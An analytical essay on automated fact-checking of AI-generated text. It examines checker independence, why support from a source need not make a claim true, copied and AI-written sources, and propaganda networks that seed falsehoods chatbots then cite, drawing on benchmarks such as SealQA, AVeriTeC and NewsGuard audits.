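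Still, GPT-5.6 Luna's mistake about PayPal resembles the unfinished attempts. It confirmed the wrong chief executive after one search, without opening any pages, so it had in effect stopped too early. Making the generator open the pages it cites would probably fix this with less work than adding a checker to open them afterwards.

### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Using a different model as the checker is an obvious way to lower s. How much it helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same claims, and whether they fail in the same way. If the generator gives a wrong date, the checker will still reject it if its own answer is a different wrong date, but may accept it if both models make the same error.

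The memory questions in FACTS give some idea of how often models lack the same knowledge. Five open models had failed every one of these questions. GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast then each got 16% right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 76%. Evidently, models from different companies can lack much of the same knowledge, though a much stronger model can have most of it. (Gemini 2.5 Pro had used search to propose the reference answers, which people then verified. This may have favored Gemini models a little.) These scores don't measure how often the models gave the same wrong answer, which is what would fool a checker.

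Models also tend to judge their own output favorably, so Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies for the long answers. For the short questions, a single Gemini judge produced the same rankings as a panel of models from three companies. Those judgments only required comparing an answer with a known correct one, which left little room for the judge's own beliefs to affect the result. There is much more room for this when a checker must decide whether an ambiguous passage supports a claim.

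A model's earlier errors can also lead to new ones within the same conversation. In *HALLUHARD*, error rates rose in later turns on the subjects that required citations, and models repeated some of their own wrong references. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers to research questions, and Opus repeated 10 of 256. A checker that reads the whole conversation before judging a claim could pick up the same mistakes.

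### What a checker has that the generator lacked

The two searches are different tasks, so the second does not simply duplicate the first. A generator asked how researchers test language models for factual errors has to find a dozen papers and say something about each. By the time it describes SimpleQA, that paper is one of many in its prompt, and it may have seen only a summary. A checker has one finished sentence to check and can search the SimpleQA paper for a specific detail, such as whether the benchmark's answers change over time. DeepFact-Eval searches documents in this way, and it found many faults in reports whose generator had already searched at length.

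A generator could do the same by rereading each source after drafting a sentence about it, since the sentence has to exist before anyone can compare it with the source. The generator would then be acting as a checker, so the choice between writing and checking is partly a choice of what to call the extra work.

How to make the second check independent depends on the error it is meant to catch. To catch a misreported source, the checker should read the same source afresh. It should receive the claim, enough context to understand it, and the full text of the cited source, including PDFs, but not the generator's reasoning, notes or earlier answers. A different model may help, but only if it reads at least as well as the one it replaces, since a weaker model from another company could add more errors than it removes.

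If the page the generator used is wrong or out of date, the checker has to look elsewhere, with a query built from the claim and perhaps a different search engine. It should favor pages the generator didn't use, and the most recent ones for facts that can change. Sites that copied the same error don't independently confirm each other. A query that repeats the claim may bring up pages that make the same claim. For the PayPal claim, searching for the company's current chief executive is more likely to expose the error than searching for the old one's name.

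Several experiments support opening the full page, and the case for hiding the earlier conversation rests on the repeated references. Using another search engine could plausibly help, but it has less evidence behind it.

### A fair test

A comparison at equal total cost would show whether a separate check is worth having. Suppose each answer may cost 50 cents, including model calls, searches and the reading of pages. The same questions would go to four systems:

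- The generator spends all 50 cents on searching, reading and writing.
- The generator spends part of the money, and the same model with the same search engine checks the result.
- A different model does the checking, with the same search engine.
- A different model does the checking and must also look for pages the generator didn't use.

The second and third systems differ only in the model, and the third and fourth only in the sources, so the results would show whether independence in either is worth its share of the budget. Each system's best split of the budget between the first attempt and checking should first be found on a separate set of questions. Otherwise, checking might appear to help only because the first attempt was too short, as on MATH500.

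People who don't know which system wrote each answer would then label the claims in the final texts against full sources. They would record whether each remaining error came from a misread page, a bad page or no page. They would also have to count the true and useful claims that are left, because a checker can reduce errors by deleting much of the answer.

If the first system left as few errors as the others, the money would be better spent on writing the text than on checking it. Without the data I can only guess, but the results on misreported sources suggest that the second system might already do well on research questions, and that only the fourth would do much about errors from outdated pages.

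Labeling would take the most work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 25%, the test would need about 1,250 claims per system. The annotators in *HALLUHARD* took around ten hours to label some 120 claims, so each system would take roughly 100 hours. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 claims and more than 550 hours per system. Errors tend to cluster within an answer, so both tests would need even more claims. It is therefore more practical to start with hard questions, where errors are more common.

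## Does support from a source make a claim true?

A checker that reads every page perfectly will still approve a false claim if the page supporting it is wrong or out of date. For example, an old article misled GPT-5.6 Luna about PayPal's chief executive.

### Three statements behind one verdict

People can take the verdict "supported" to mean any of these:

- The cited source says this.
- The sources searched, taken together, say this.
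- This is so.

In the PayPal case, the cited article named Alex Chriss as chief executive, a wider search could have found news of his replacement, and he no longer had the job. The table shows what is needed to establish each of these statements.

| Statement | What can establish it | How the claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source says this | Reading the cited passage in context | The source is wrong |
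| The sources searched, taken together, say this | Searching widely and comparing the pages | The search missed better sources, or the pages are wrong |
| This is so | Evidence about the matter itself, such as a measurement or an official record | The measurement or record is faulty |

Comparing a citation with the cited paper addresses the first row. SAFE, VeriScore and DeepFact-Eval address the second because they search more widely. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval partly because citation checks treat support from one text as support from the scientific consensus. For the third row, a checker that only reads documents has to rely on someone else's measurement or record and assess whether that person was in a position to know.

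Errors in the sources limit what even a perfect checker can catch. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are false. The generator misread a page or invented something in 40 cases, and correctly copied a page that was wrong in the other 10. A checker that reads the same pages without mistakes catches 40 of the 50, or 80%. If a better generator makes only 5 mistakes of its own but copies the same 10 errors, the checker catches 5 of 15, or a third. The 10 copied errors pass in both cases. As generators get better at reading, a larger share of their false claims will be copied from sources, and comparing the text with those sources can't reveal them.

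### "According to this source"

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a careful definition of support, which they call attribution. It applies to a statement s, a time t and a set of passages P. The statement is attributable to the passages if an ordinary listener would, "with a chosen level of confidence", agree that

According to P, s

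where s has the meaning it would have at time t.

One example is the statement "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but a listener can work it out, so the statement passes. The definition therefore allows some inference, but how much is a matter of judgement. Another example adds the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. To accept this, a listener has to know that the trilogy consists of those films and assume that all three figures are for the theatrical versions.

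The statement also has to make sense on its own, as in decomposition, so annotators decide whether they can understand it before they decide whether the source supports it.

The definition deliberately does not consider whether the source is right. If the passage wrongly gave Harrison's year of birth as 1941, the statement that he was 27 would pass and a statement of his correct age would fail. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether statements are factual. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, noting that a real system could choose its sources for their trustworthiness.

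Wikipedia's editors follow a similar rule. Under the verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source, and editors tag unsourced statements "citation needed". Editors can't add a claim just because they know it from personal experience, even if it is correct. For years the policy described this standard as "verifiability, not truth". Unlike the attribution test, the policy requires the source to be reliable, and editors often argue about which sources are.

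### How a supported claim can be false

Sometimes a source is mistaken or made up. In May 2005 an anonymous editor created a Wikipedia article stating that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. The article was a hoax, but no one corrected it until September. During those months, a checker that used Wikipedia as its reference, as FActScore does, would have marked the accusation as supported.

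People now produce such sources to influence politics. Euronews (2025) reported on a test that asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The story came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used an AI-generated recording of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated it as fact. Several of them linked to sites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. If those sites carried the same story, a citation check would have found nothing wrong.

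Other sources were correct when they were written but are now out of date. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, one chatbot answered that donations had to be declared above £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for individual candidates. The threshold for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. Pages from before the change would support both figures, though only the one for candidates was still correct.

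A source can also be discredited without any change to its text. In 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010. A copy saved before then carries no retraction notice, so a checker that reads it will find the suggested link just as a citation describes it. The checker would have to look up the paper's current status to discover the retraction.

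An accurate source can support a misleading claim if the evidence is cherry-picked. Around 2008, people who doubted global warming often said that the world hadn't warmed since 1998. Temperature records show that 1998 was hotter than 2008. But 1998 was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, and the 2000s as a whole were hotter than the 1990s. A checker that compares only 1998 and 2008 will find support for the claim. It also needs to look at the years before and between them, but nothing in the claim's wording indicates that it should.

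Finally, a source may only report what someone else said. The Reuters Institute asked chatbots whether the Labour Party's plans would save families up to £300 a year on energy bills from 2030, and found that one answer was false or misleading. The £300 came from a report that estimated how much lower the average bill would be in 2030 than in mid-2023 if the UK met its targets for cutting carbon emissions. The report hadn't assessed Labour's plans. A news article that accurately reports the promise supports the claim that Labour made it, but not the claim that families will save the money. This distinction is easily lost when a checker is given only a snippet, or when decomposition drops the words "Labour says".

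Detecting each of these faults requires information that the matching passage usually lacks, such as who runs the site, when the page last changed, or where a figure came from. A checker can often find this information, but it has to be instructed to look for it.

### When sources disagree

VeriScore gives a claim the same label, "inconclusive", whether the checker finds one page for it and one against it or finds nothing at all. A reader who sees that label can't tell whether the matter is disputed or obscure.

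AVeriTeC's fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers such disputes, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues let annotators give several answers to one question so that disagreement stays visible. Checkers have struggled with this label. In the first contest based on the dataset, all the prototypes built by a team from the Czech Technical University had an F1 score close to zero on it. The team then trained a separate classifier to recognize only these claims, but it failed to learn the task (*AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, 2024). Fewer than 7% of the training claims had the label.

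The same team won the second contest in 2025, with a score of 33.17%. Entrants could use only open models that ran on a single graphics processor, and had to return a verdict within a minute from a fixed collection of documents (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The score counts a correct verdict only if the evidence also matches the human annotators' evidence closely enough, so it is lower than the share of correct verdicts. It also doesn't show how the winner did on conflicting evidence.

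There is no settled way to grade evidence. The old scoring method compared the wording of a system's evidence with that of the annotators' evidence, while the new one uses a language model to compare the content. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) lists five systems, and the one that scored highest under the old method (0.49) scored lowest under the new one (0.20).

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026) gives a more direct result: an F1 below 0.18 on the conflicting label for every model tested. A model with precision and recall of 0.18 would find fewer than one in five conflicting claims, and more than four in five of the claims it labeled conflicting should have a different label.

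The paper attributes the problem to the label as much as to the models, because the label covers both disagreement between sources and selective use of evidence by a claim. In one example, the claim was that a company had lobbied against a safety regulation. The annotators labeled it "conflicting", although the evidence contained only one side and so gave a checker no conflict to find. The model answered "refuted". Incomplete searches make the problem worse, since part of the evidence on a claim can look like a contradiction when the full evidence would not.

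It would be better to report separately whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. When sources seem to disagree, the checker should first look for an explanation, such as different dates, places or definitions. For example, one figure for France's population may include the overseas departments while another leaves them out. The checker can then say under which conditions the claim holds. If the disagreement remains, it should say so and give the strongest source on each side with its date. If a claim is accurate but misleading, the checker should add a separate warning that gives the missing context.

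Professional fact-checkers also use finer grades. The American organization PolitiFact rates statements on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models predicted the ratings of more than 6,000 statements. They did poorly, even with web search and extra reasoning. The scale is probably part of the difficulty, since two careful people could disagree about neighboring grades. As the title indicates, the models could do better with selected evidence, but whoever selects it has already largely decided which sources matter.

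A checker may also miss a disagreement because its search returns only one side. In an audit, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI asked six chatbots about news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. English-language sources may give different figures from local ones, so a checker that also relies mainly on English-language sources could find that they agree without seeing the local reports.

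### What happens when search results mislead

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents questions that each have a single correct answer, supported by at least one web page, but for which a search returns either a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer at all. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. Its subset, Seal-0, has 111 questions that several 2024 and 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, failed on every one of 10 to 15 attempts.

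The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| o3 | – | 14.4 | – | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

GPT-4.1's zeros result from how the researchers chose the questions. Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard. On facts that never change, its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2%, apparently because misleading pages led it to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly without search. On facts that change within a year, its accuracy rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%.

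GPT-5 scored much higher with search. One likely reason is that OpenAI's models ran their own searches, while a program pasted Google results into DeepSeek's prompt. Pham and colleagues also tested the GPT-5 models after publishing the questions, so they may have found some answers online. These scores are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Pham and colleagues report that useless search results did more harm than conflicting ones, but the evidence is thin. With search, o3 answered 34.7% of the questions with conflicting results and 30.0% of those with useless ones. By the published percentages, that is 50 of 144 and 33 of 110, a difference that could easily be chance. They also found no reliable benefit from more reasoning, and suggest that a model that reasons longer may get caught up in the misleading material. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and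 high effort. Those scores are only three to six questions apart, so they are consistent with that explanation but are weak evidence for it.

Even when GPT-4.1 received only documents that contained or implied the right answer, it answered just 48.0% of Seal-Hard questions correctly, so bad search results aren't the whole problem. People found the questions hard too. Five graduate-level researchers, with Google and up to 15 minutes per question, averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50. When they were given five pages for each question, one right and four conflicting or misleading, they averaged 50.4%. The best of them reached 72.0%. On the same sample, o3 got 28.0%.

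SealQA tests question answering, but a checker has to deal with the same pages. The scores show that opening the right page isn't always enough, because the checker also has to recognize it as the right one. SealQA's questions are far harder than ordinary ones, so the scores don't measure how often misleading pages cause errors in normal use.

### A claim needs a date

George Harrison died on 29 November 2001, so the sentence "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2020. Rashkin and colleagues include a time in their definition to handle such sentences. The time matters just as much when the fact itself changes, and those changes are harder for a checker to notice.

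How quickly a source goes out of date depends on the fact. If changes come at random, once every L years on average, the chance that a page is still right after d years is

e^(−d/L)

Suppose a company replaces its chief executive every seven years on average. A month-old article then has about a 99% chance of still naming the right person, and a two-year-old article about a 75% chance. A checker that relies on the two-year-old article would be wrong about a quarter of the time, even if it read the article perfectly. An article's age hardly matters for a claim about someone's birthplace, because a birthplace doesn't change.

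Searching doesn't reliably prevent outdated answers, because old pages stay online. On Seal-Hard, o3 with search correctly answered 39.2% of questions about unchanging facts, but only 17.2% of those whose answers usually change within a year.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, measures this kind of error by asking the same questions every day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, its staff questioned several leading chatbots daily for ten weeks. They annotated repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on five criteria:

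- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Such an answer could have word-for-word support from an official page and still mislead someone in Scotland. In a handful of cases, answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model's answer became incoherent.

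A different answer on Monday isn't necessarily a fault. The policy may have changed overnight, so Sunday's answer was right when the chatbot gave it. The search engine may have returned different pages, or the model's output may have varied by chance, as it did in the repeated runs by Pavlíček and colleagues. To tell these apart, a checker should record the date the claim is about and the dates of the source and the check. A stored verdict without these dates can go out of date.

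### What a source is good for

Sources are still useful, because a claim with a source is much easier to dispute than one without. Someone who doubts the £300 saving can open the report behind it and check its estimate. The argument is then about a particular document, with an author, a date and a method, rather than about whether to trust a chatbot. The reader may also have information about the source that the checker lacks, such as a newspaper's poor record on health.

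When a claim is about what a source says, support from that source is nearly enough to show that the claim is true. If a tenant asks whether the lease allows pets, the wording of the current lease mostly answers the question. The same applies to claims about what a speaker said in a recorded debate or what score a paper reports.

A generator can name the source in the sentence, as in "Guidance from early 2023 gives the threshold as £7,500." This sentence is true, and readers can see from the date that the figure may have changed. A support check can fully verify it. But a donor wants to know what the law requires today, which is a slightly different question.

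Traceability is enough when readers are able to judge the source and likely to look at it. A doctor who opens the cited guideline, for example, can tell whether it fits the patient. But Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The others can only treat a citation as a sign that the answer is reliable, and it may be as poor a sign as PerplexityAI's citations were in 2023.

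Support from a source is also not enough when nobody reads the output before something acts on it. When a program uses verdicts to train a model, or an agent looks up a payment threshold and fills in a form, no one is there to notice that the page is from 2023. The checker therefore has to judge the source as well as whether it supports the claim. For the payment threshold, that means finding the rule currently in force on the regulator's own site, even if ten other pages support the old figure.

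## Do several agreeing sources make a claim more certain?

A checker that finds five pages that agree with a claim may treat the claim as more certain than if it had found only one. That is reasonable if the five authors checked the claim independently, but not if four of them copied the fifth.

### Counting sources in odds

Suppose a source would report a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Its report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8 / 0.2, or four. With three independent sources of this kind,

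odds afterwards = odds before × 4 × 4 × 4

Even odds become 64 to 1, a 98% chance that the claim is true. If the second and third sources copied the first, they would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

Usually a checker can't tell whether one page copied another. Let c be the chance that the second source copied the first. Once the first has made the claim, the second multiplies the odds by

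(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

| Chance that the second source is a copy | It multiplies the odds by | Chance that the claim is true, given both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 94% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 81% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 80% |

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann analyze such cases by considering how far the sources depend on one another, how far each can be trusted, and whether the reports are believable and fit together. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they describe coherence as raising confidence when the reports come from independent and partially reliable sources. Reliability matters because sources that would make the claim regardless of the facts don't change the odds that it is true, however many of them agree. In *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021),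 Poston discusses several proofs that, under certain conditions, agreement can't raise the probability of a claim.

In section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, as Hauptli's lecture supplement paraphrases it, Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a remembered timetable against another memory of it to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline.

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence when they agree on a specific detail than when they agree on a yes-or-no question. If a source gets a date wrong 20% of the time, and ten wrong dates are equally likely, it gives any particular wrong date only 2% of the time. Its report therefore multiplies the odds that the date is right by 40 (80% divided by 2%). With the same error rate on a yes-or-no question, its answer would multiply the odds by only four. Two pages that share an unusual mistake probably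 share an origin, because independent sources would rarely make the same one.

### How one report becomes several pages

Much copying online is open and legitimate. In August 2026 the American radio network NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a report by Huo Jingnan. The local stations Michigan Public and WKMS republished the same text on their own sites. WKMS's copy has a hidden tag with the original's address, so a program could recognize the two pages as one source.

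Rewritten copies are harder to spot. The Media Copilot, a news site, published *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), a summary of NPR's test drafted by AI and edited by Romy Abu-Fadel. NPR reports that the cited pages failed to support about 1 in 9 claims in Google's AI summaries, while The Media Copilot gives the figure as about 11%. Both articles took the number from the same paper by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. A checker that looked for copies only by matching text would count the two articles as separate confirmations of a single measurement.

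Copying can also be circular. In 2009 someone added a wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch. The BBC repeated it in a 2011 article. Primary sources gave the year as 1989, but editors found the error hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. Editors permanently restored the correct year only after a local American broadcaster covered the error in 2019. Between 2011 and 2019, a checker could have found Wikipedia and the BBC in agreement, although the BBC had probably relied on Wikipedia.

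### Evidence written by AI

Language models now write many of the pages that other models cite. In *Synthetic Sources*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These figures are probably too low, because Pangram flagged none of 200 texts written by people but missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text.

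According to the published totals, at most 4% of the pages cited by the four chatbots appeared in more than one chatbot's answers. A second chatbot therefore usually cites different pages, but those pages may repeat the same original report as the first chatbot's pages.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, report a far higher figure for ChatGPT. They classified 38.9% of its references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm, and most of their questions asked for the best product, place or person of some kind, the kind of question marketers write pages to answer. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. On more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the June figure was 27.5%. They left out questions with one correct answer, so their figures are weak evidence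 about the pages a checker would find for a claim about someone's birthplace.

A page written by AI can still be accurate. In an experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), AI-written pages made up 67% of a collection and more than 80% of what a search returned, yet the accuracy of the answers stayed stable. Those pages were high quality and written to rank well in searches. AI writing makes sources less independent before it makes them less accurate. If ten websites use the same model to find out when Casio released a watch, their articles may all repeat what it learned in training. If that model also wrote the text under review, the checker is comparing the model's claim with the same model's output.

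Druck and Smith simulated this loop. GPT-5.2 Chat answered each question ten times using five to ten web pages. They turned one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and repeated the process. At the start, all ten answers named exactly the same products, places or people for 3% of the "best" questions. This rose to 23% after one replacement and to 88% by the end, although no one had added any new evidence.

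The agreement also departed from what the original pages had favored. In a version of the simulation that replaced all the pages at once, every answer about the best video games initially included *Half-Life*, but none did by the tenth round. Models also cited articles based on their own answers more often than chance would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. Answers to factual questions may be less affected, because a page with the right answer can contradict the copies.

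### Searching for agreement

The wording of a query affects whether the retrieved pages agree with the claim being checked. Search engines favor pages that resemble the query, and a page that repeats a claim usually resembles it more closely than one that gives a different answer. VeriScore, for example, uses each claim unchanged as its query. Searching for "The Casio F-91W was released in 1991" is likely to bring up pages that contain 1991, while a page that says 1989 may rank too low to reach the checker.

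A search query worded like the claim can find agreeing pages even when the claim is false, which weakens the evidence from any agreeing page it finds. Suppose such a query finds at least one agreeing page for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Finding an agreeing page then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, however careful the page's author was.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) avoid the problem when they check encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. Their program searches only for the subject's name, so the article's claims can't influence which evidence it finds. It looks at Wikipedia first. A separate search covers 133 websites that they selected for quality and blocks copies of Wikipedia, so the copies don't count as a second source.

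But a general page may not mention the detail, which leaves more claims unsettled. A query that names the detail but omits the answer, such as "Casio F-91W release year", is a sensible compromise. It gives pages with the right year and pages with the wrong one a fair chance of appearing, though it can't help if nearly all the writers copied the wrong year.

### Planted stories

Some people deliberately publish many copies of a false story. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes how a story spread through enough fringe outlets can end up in chatbots' summaries. Each new site adds another agreeing page but no new evidence.

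How often this works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots using false claims from the pro-Russian Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They also conclude that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, targets chatbots more than human readers. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48% of their answers.

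In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less repetition. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Only 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

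Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Even if those five had produced all 21 bad answers, their rate would have been 13%, so NewsGuard's choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two teams tested different sets of chatbots and may have counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also didn't publish its full list of prompts or its coding rules, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

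The teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard attributes the errors to deliberate flooding of the web, while Alyukov and colleagues attribute them mainly to "data voids", subjects with few good pages. They note that all 34 citations of Pravda appeared in the 320 answers to prompts about narrow claims, and none in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. That fits their explanation, but the narrow prompts also closely followed the wording of Pravda's stories, which alone could have brought up those pages. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, so both explanations could be right.

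Alyukov and colleagues consider the risk to ordinary users low, because a user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. This reasoning applies less to automatic checkers, which search for specific details all the time, including many that no reliable outlet has covered.

Later tests also give a wide range of results. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers false claims in the news generally. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tests ten pro-China falsehoods in two languages. For its August 2026 report, NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true.

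| Test | Chatbots | How often they repeated or failed to challenge a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | 35% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 7% |

NewsGuard's 35% was up from 18% a year earlier, but the chatbots' rate of non-responses also fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search. Among the questions they answered, the share with false claims rose from 26% to 35%. Answers that didn't repeat the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions.

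In NPR's test, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and most of their other answers were muddled. The results for ordinary search engines matter more to someone designing a checker. The Media Copilot reports that NPR counted 18 failures in 120 cases, where a failure meant that the only relevant links on the first page of results repeated the falsehood. A checker that judged a claim by how many of those links agreed with it would have found unanimous support for the falsehood. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for some of the failures.

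### What models find convincing

A checker could make fewer mistakes by giving more weight to better sources, if it could recognize them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models of that time web pages with opposing answers to contested questions. The models' answers mostly agreed with the pages that were closely relevant to the question. Features that people tend to value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had little effect.

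Newer models still seem to confuse relevance with support. *SWARM* (2026) is a multilingual set of search results that people labeled by whether each page supports a Russian propaganda narrative. About 35% of the pages that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labeled as supporting a narrative did not support it. Many of these pages were factual discussions of the same topic. The larger GPT-5.4 also made many mistakes, although its overall F1 score of 0.73 was the best of the seven models tested.

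Telling a model which source to distrust doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from a reliable and an unreliable source and were told to ignore the unreliable one. By another model's grading, the unreliable source still influenced 9% to 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 20% to 29% of GPT-4o's, depending on the sources. It is safer for a program to remove a distrusted page before it reaches the model.

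Models sometimes judge sources well. Asked in NPR's test how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. But Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video imitating the magazine. A high rating for *Le Point* would have made this error worse, but searching the magazine's own site could have exposed it.

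### Rating sources and tracing claims

The easiest protection is a list of sites to block. Once compiled, the list takes almost no effort to apply, but it needs updating as sites change. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites in March 2025, then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK instead. Even an obvious list, such as outlets under EU sanctions, may go unused. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that researchers had found chatbots, including Gemini, citing a sanctioned outlet.

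Blocking also misses falsehoods on respectable sites. In *SWARM*, a list of propaganda sites missed 251 pages that supported a propaganda narrative, and 69% of these were on the sites of mainstream news organizations, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda, so Wikipedia can pass on planted material too. Blocking all these sites would remove far more good evidence than bad.

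An approved list such as LLMpedia's keeps out unknown sites, including new ones that imitate a news outlet, but it also excludes the local newspaper or specialist blog that may have the only good account of an event. Someone also has to decide which sites to trust, and that choice can favor some countries and languages over others.

Earlier fact-checks are another good source. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends that AI agents consult a database of them, because misleading claims often recur. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. The gap may partly reflect which stories fact-checkers choose, since those stories often get more coverage elsewhere too. A new falsehood has no fact-check yet, so this approach is least useful in the first hours or days.

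*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) proposes comparing evidence from several search engines, because each one indexes and ranks pages differently. This can uncover disagreement that one engine misses, but it can also uncover more copies. A checker should therefore group the pages that share an original and count each group once. Many copies can be found with little effort from hidden tags and near-identical text, and some of the rest from a shared citation or an unusual shared figure.

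Tracing a claim to its original source helps more, because the checker can then judge the evidence itself. For the Casio watch, the checker would look for the maker's own records instead of a third article. But tracing takes time and money. Following each of five agreeing pages back through two links means reading ten more pages. At the September 2026 prices, ten long pages cost about 2 cents to read with GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Tracing only one page from each group costs less.

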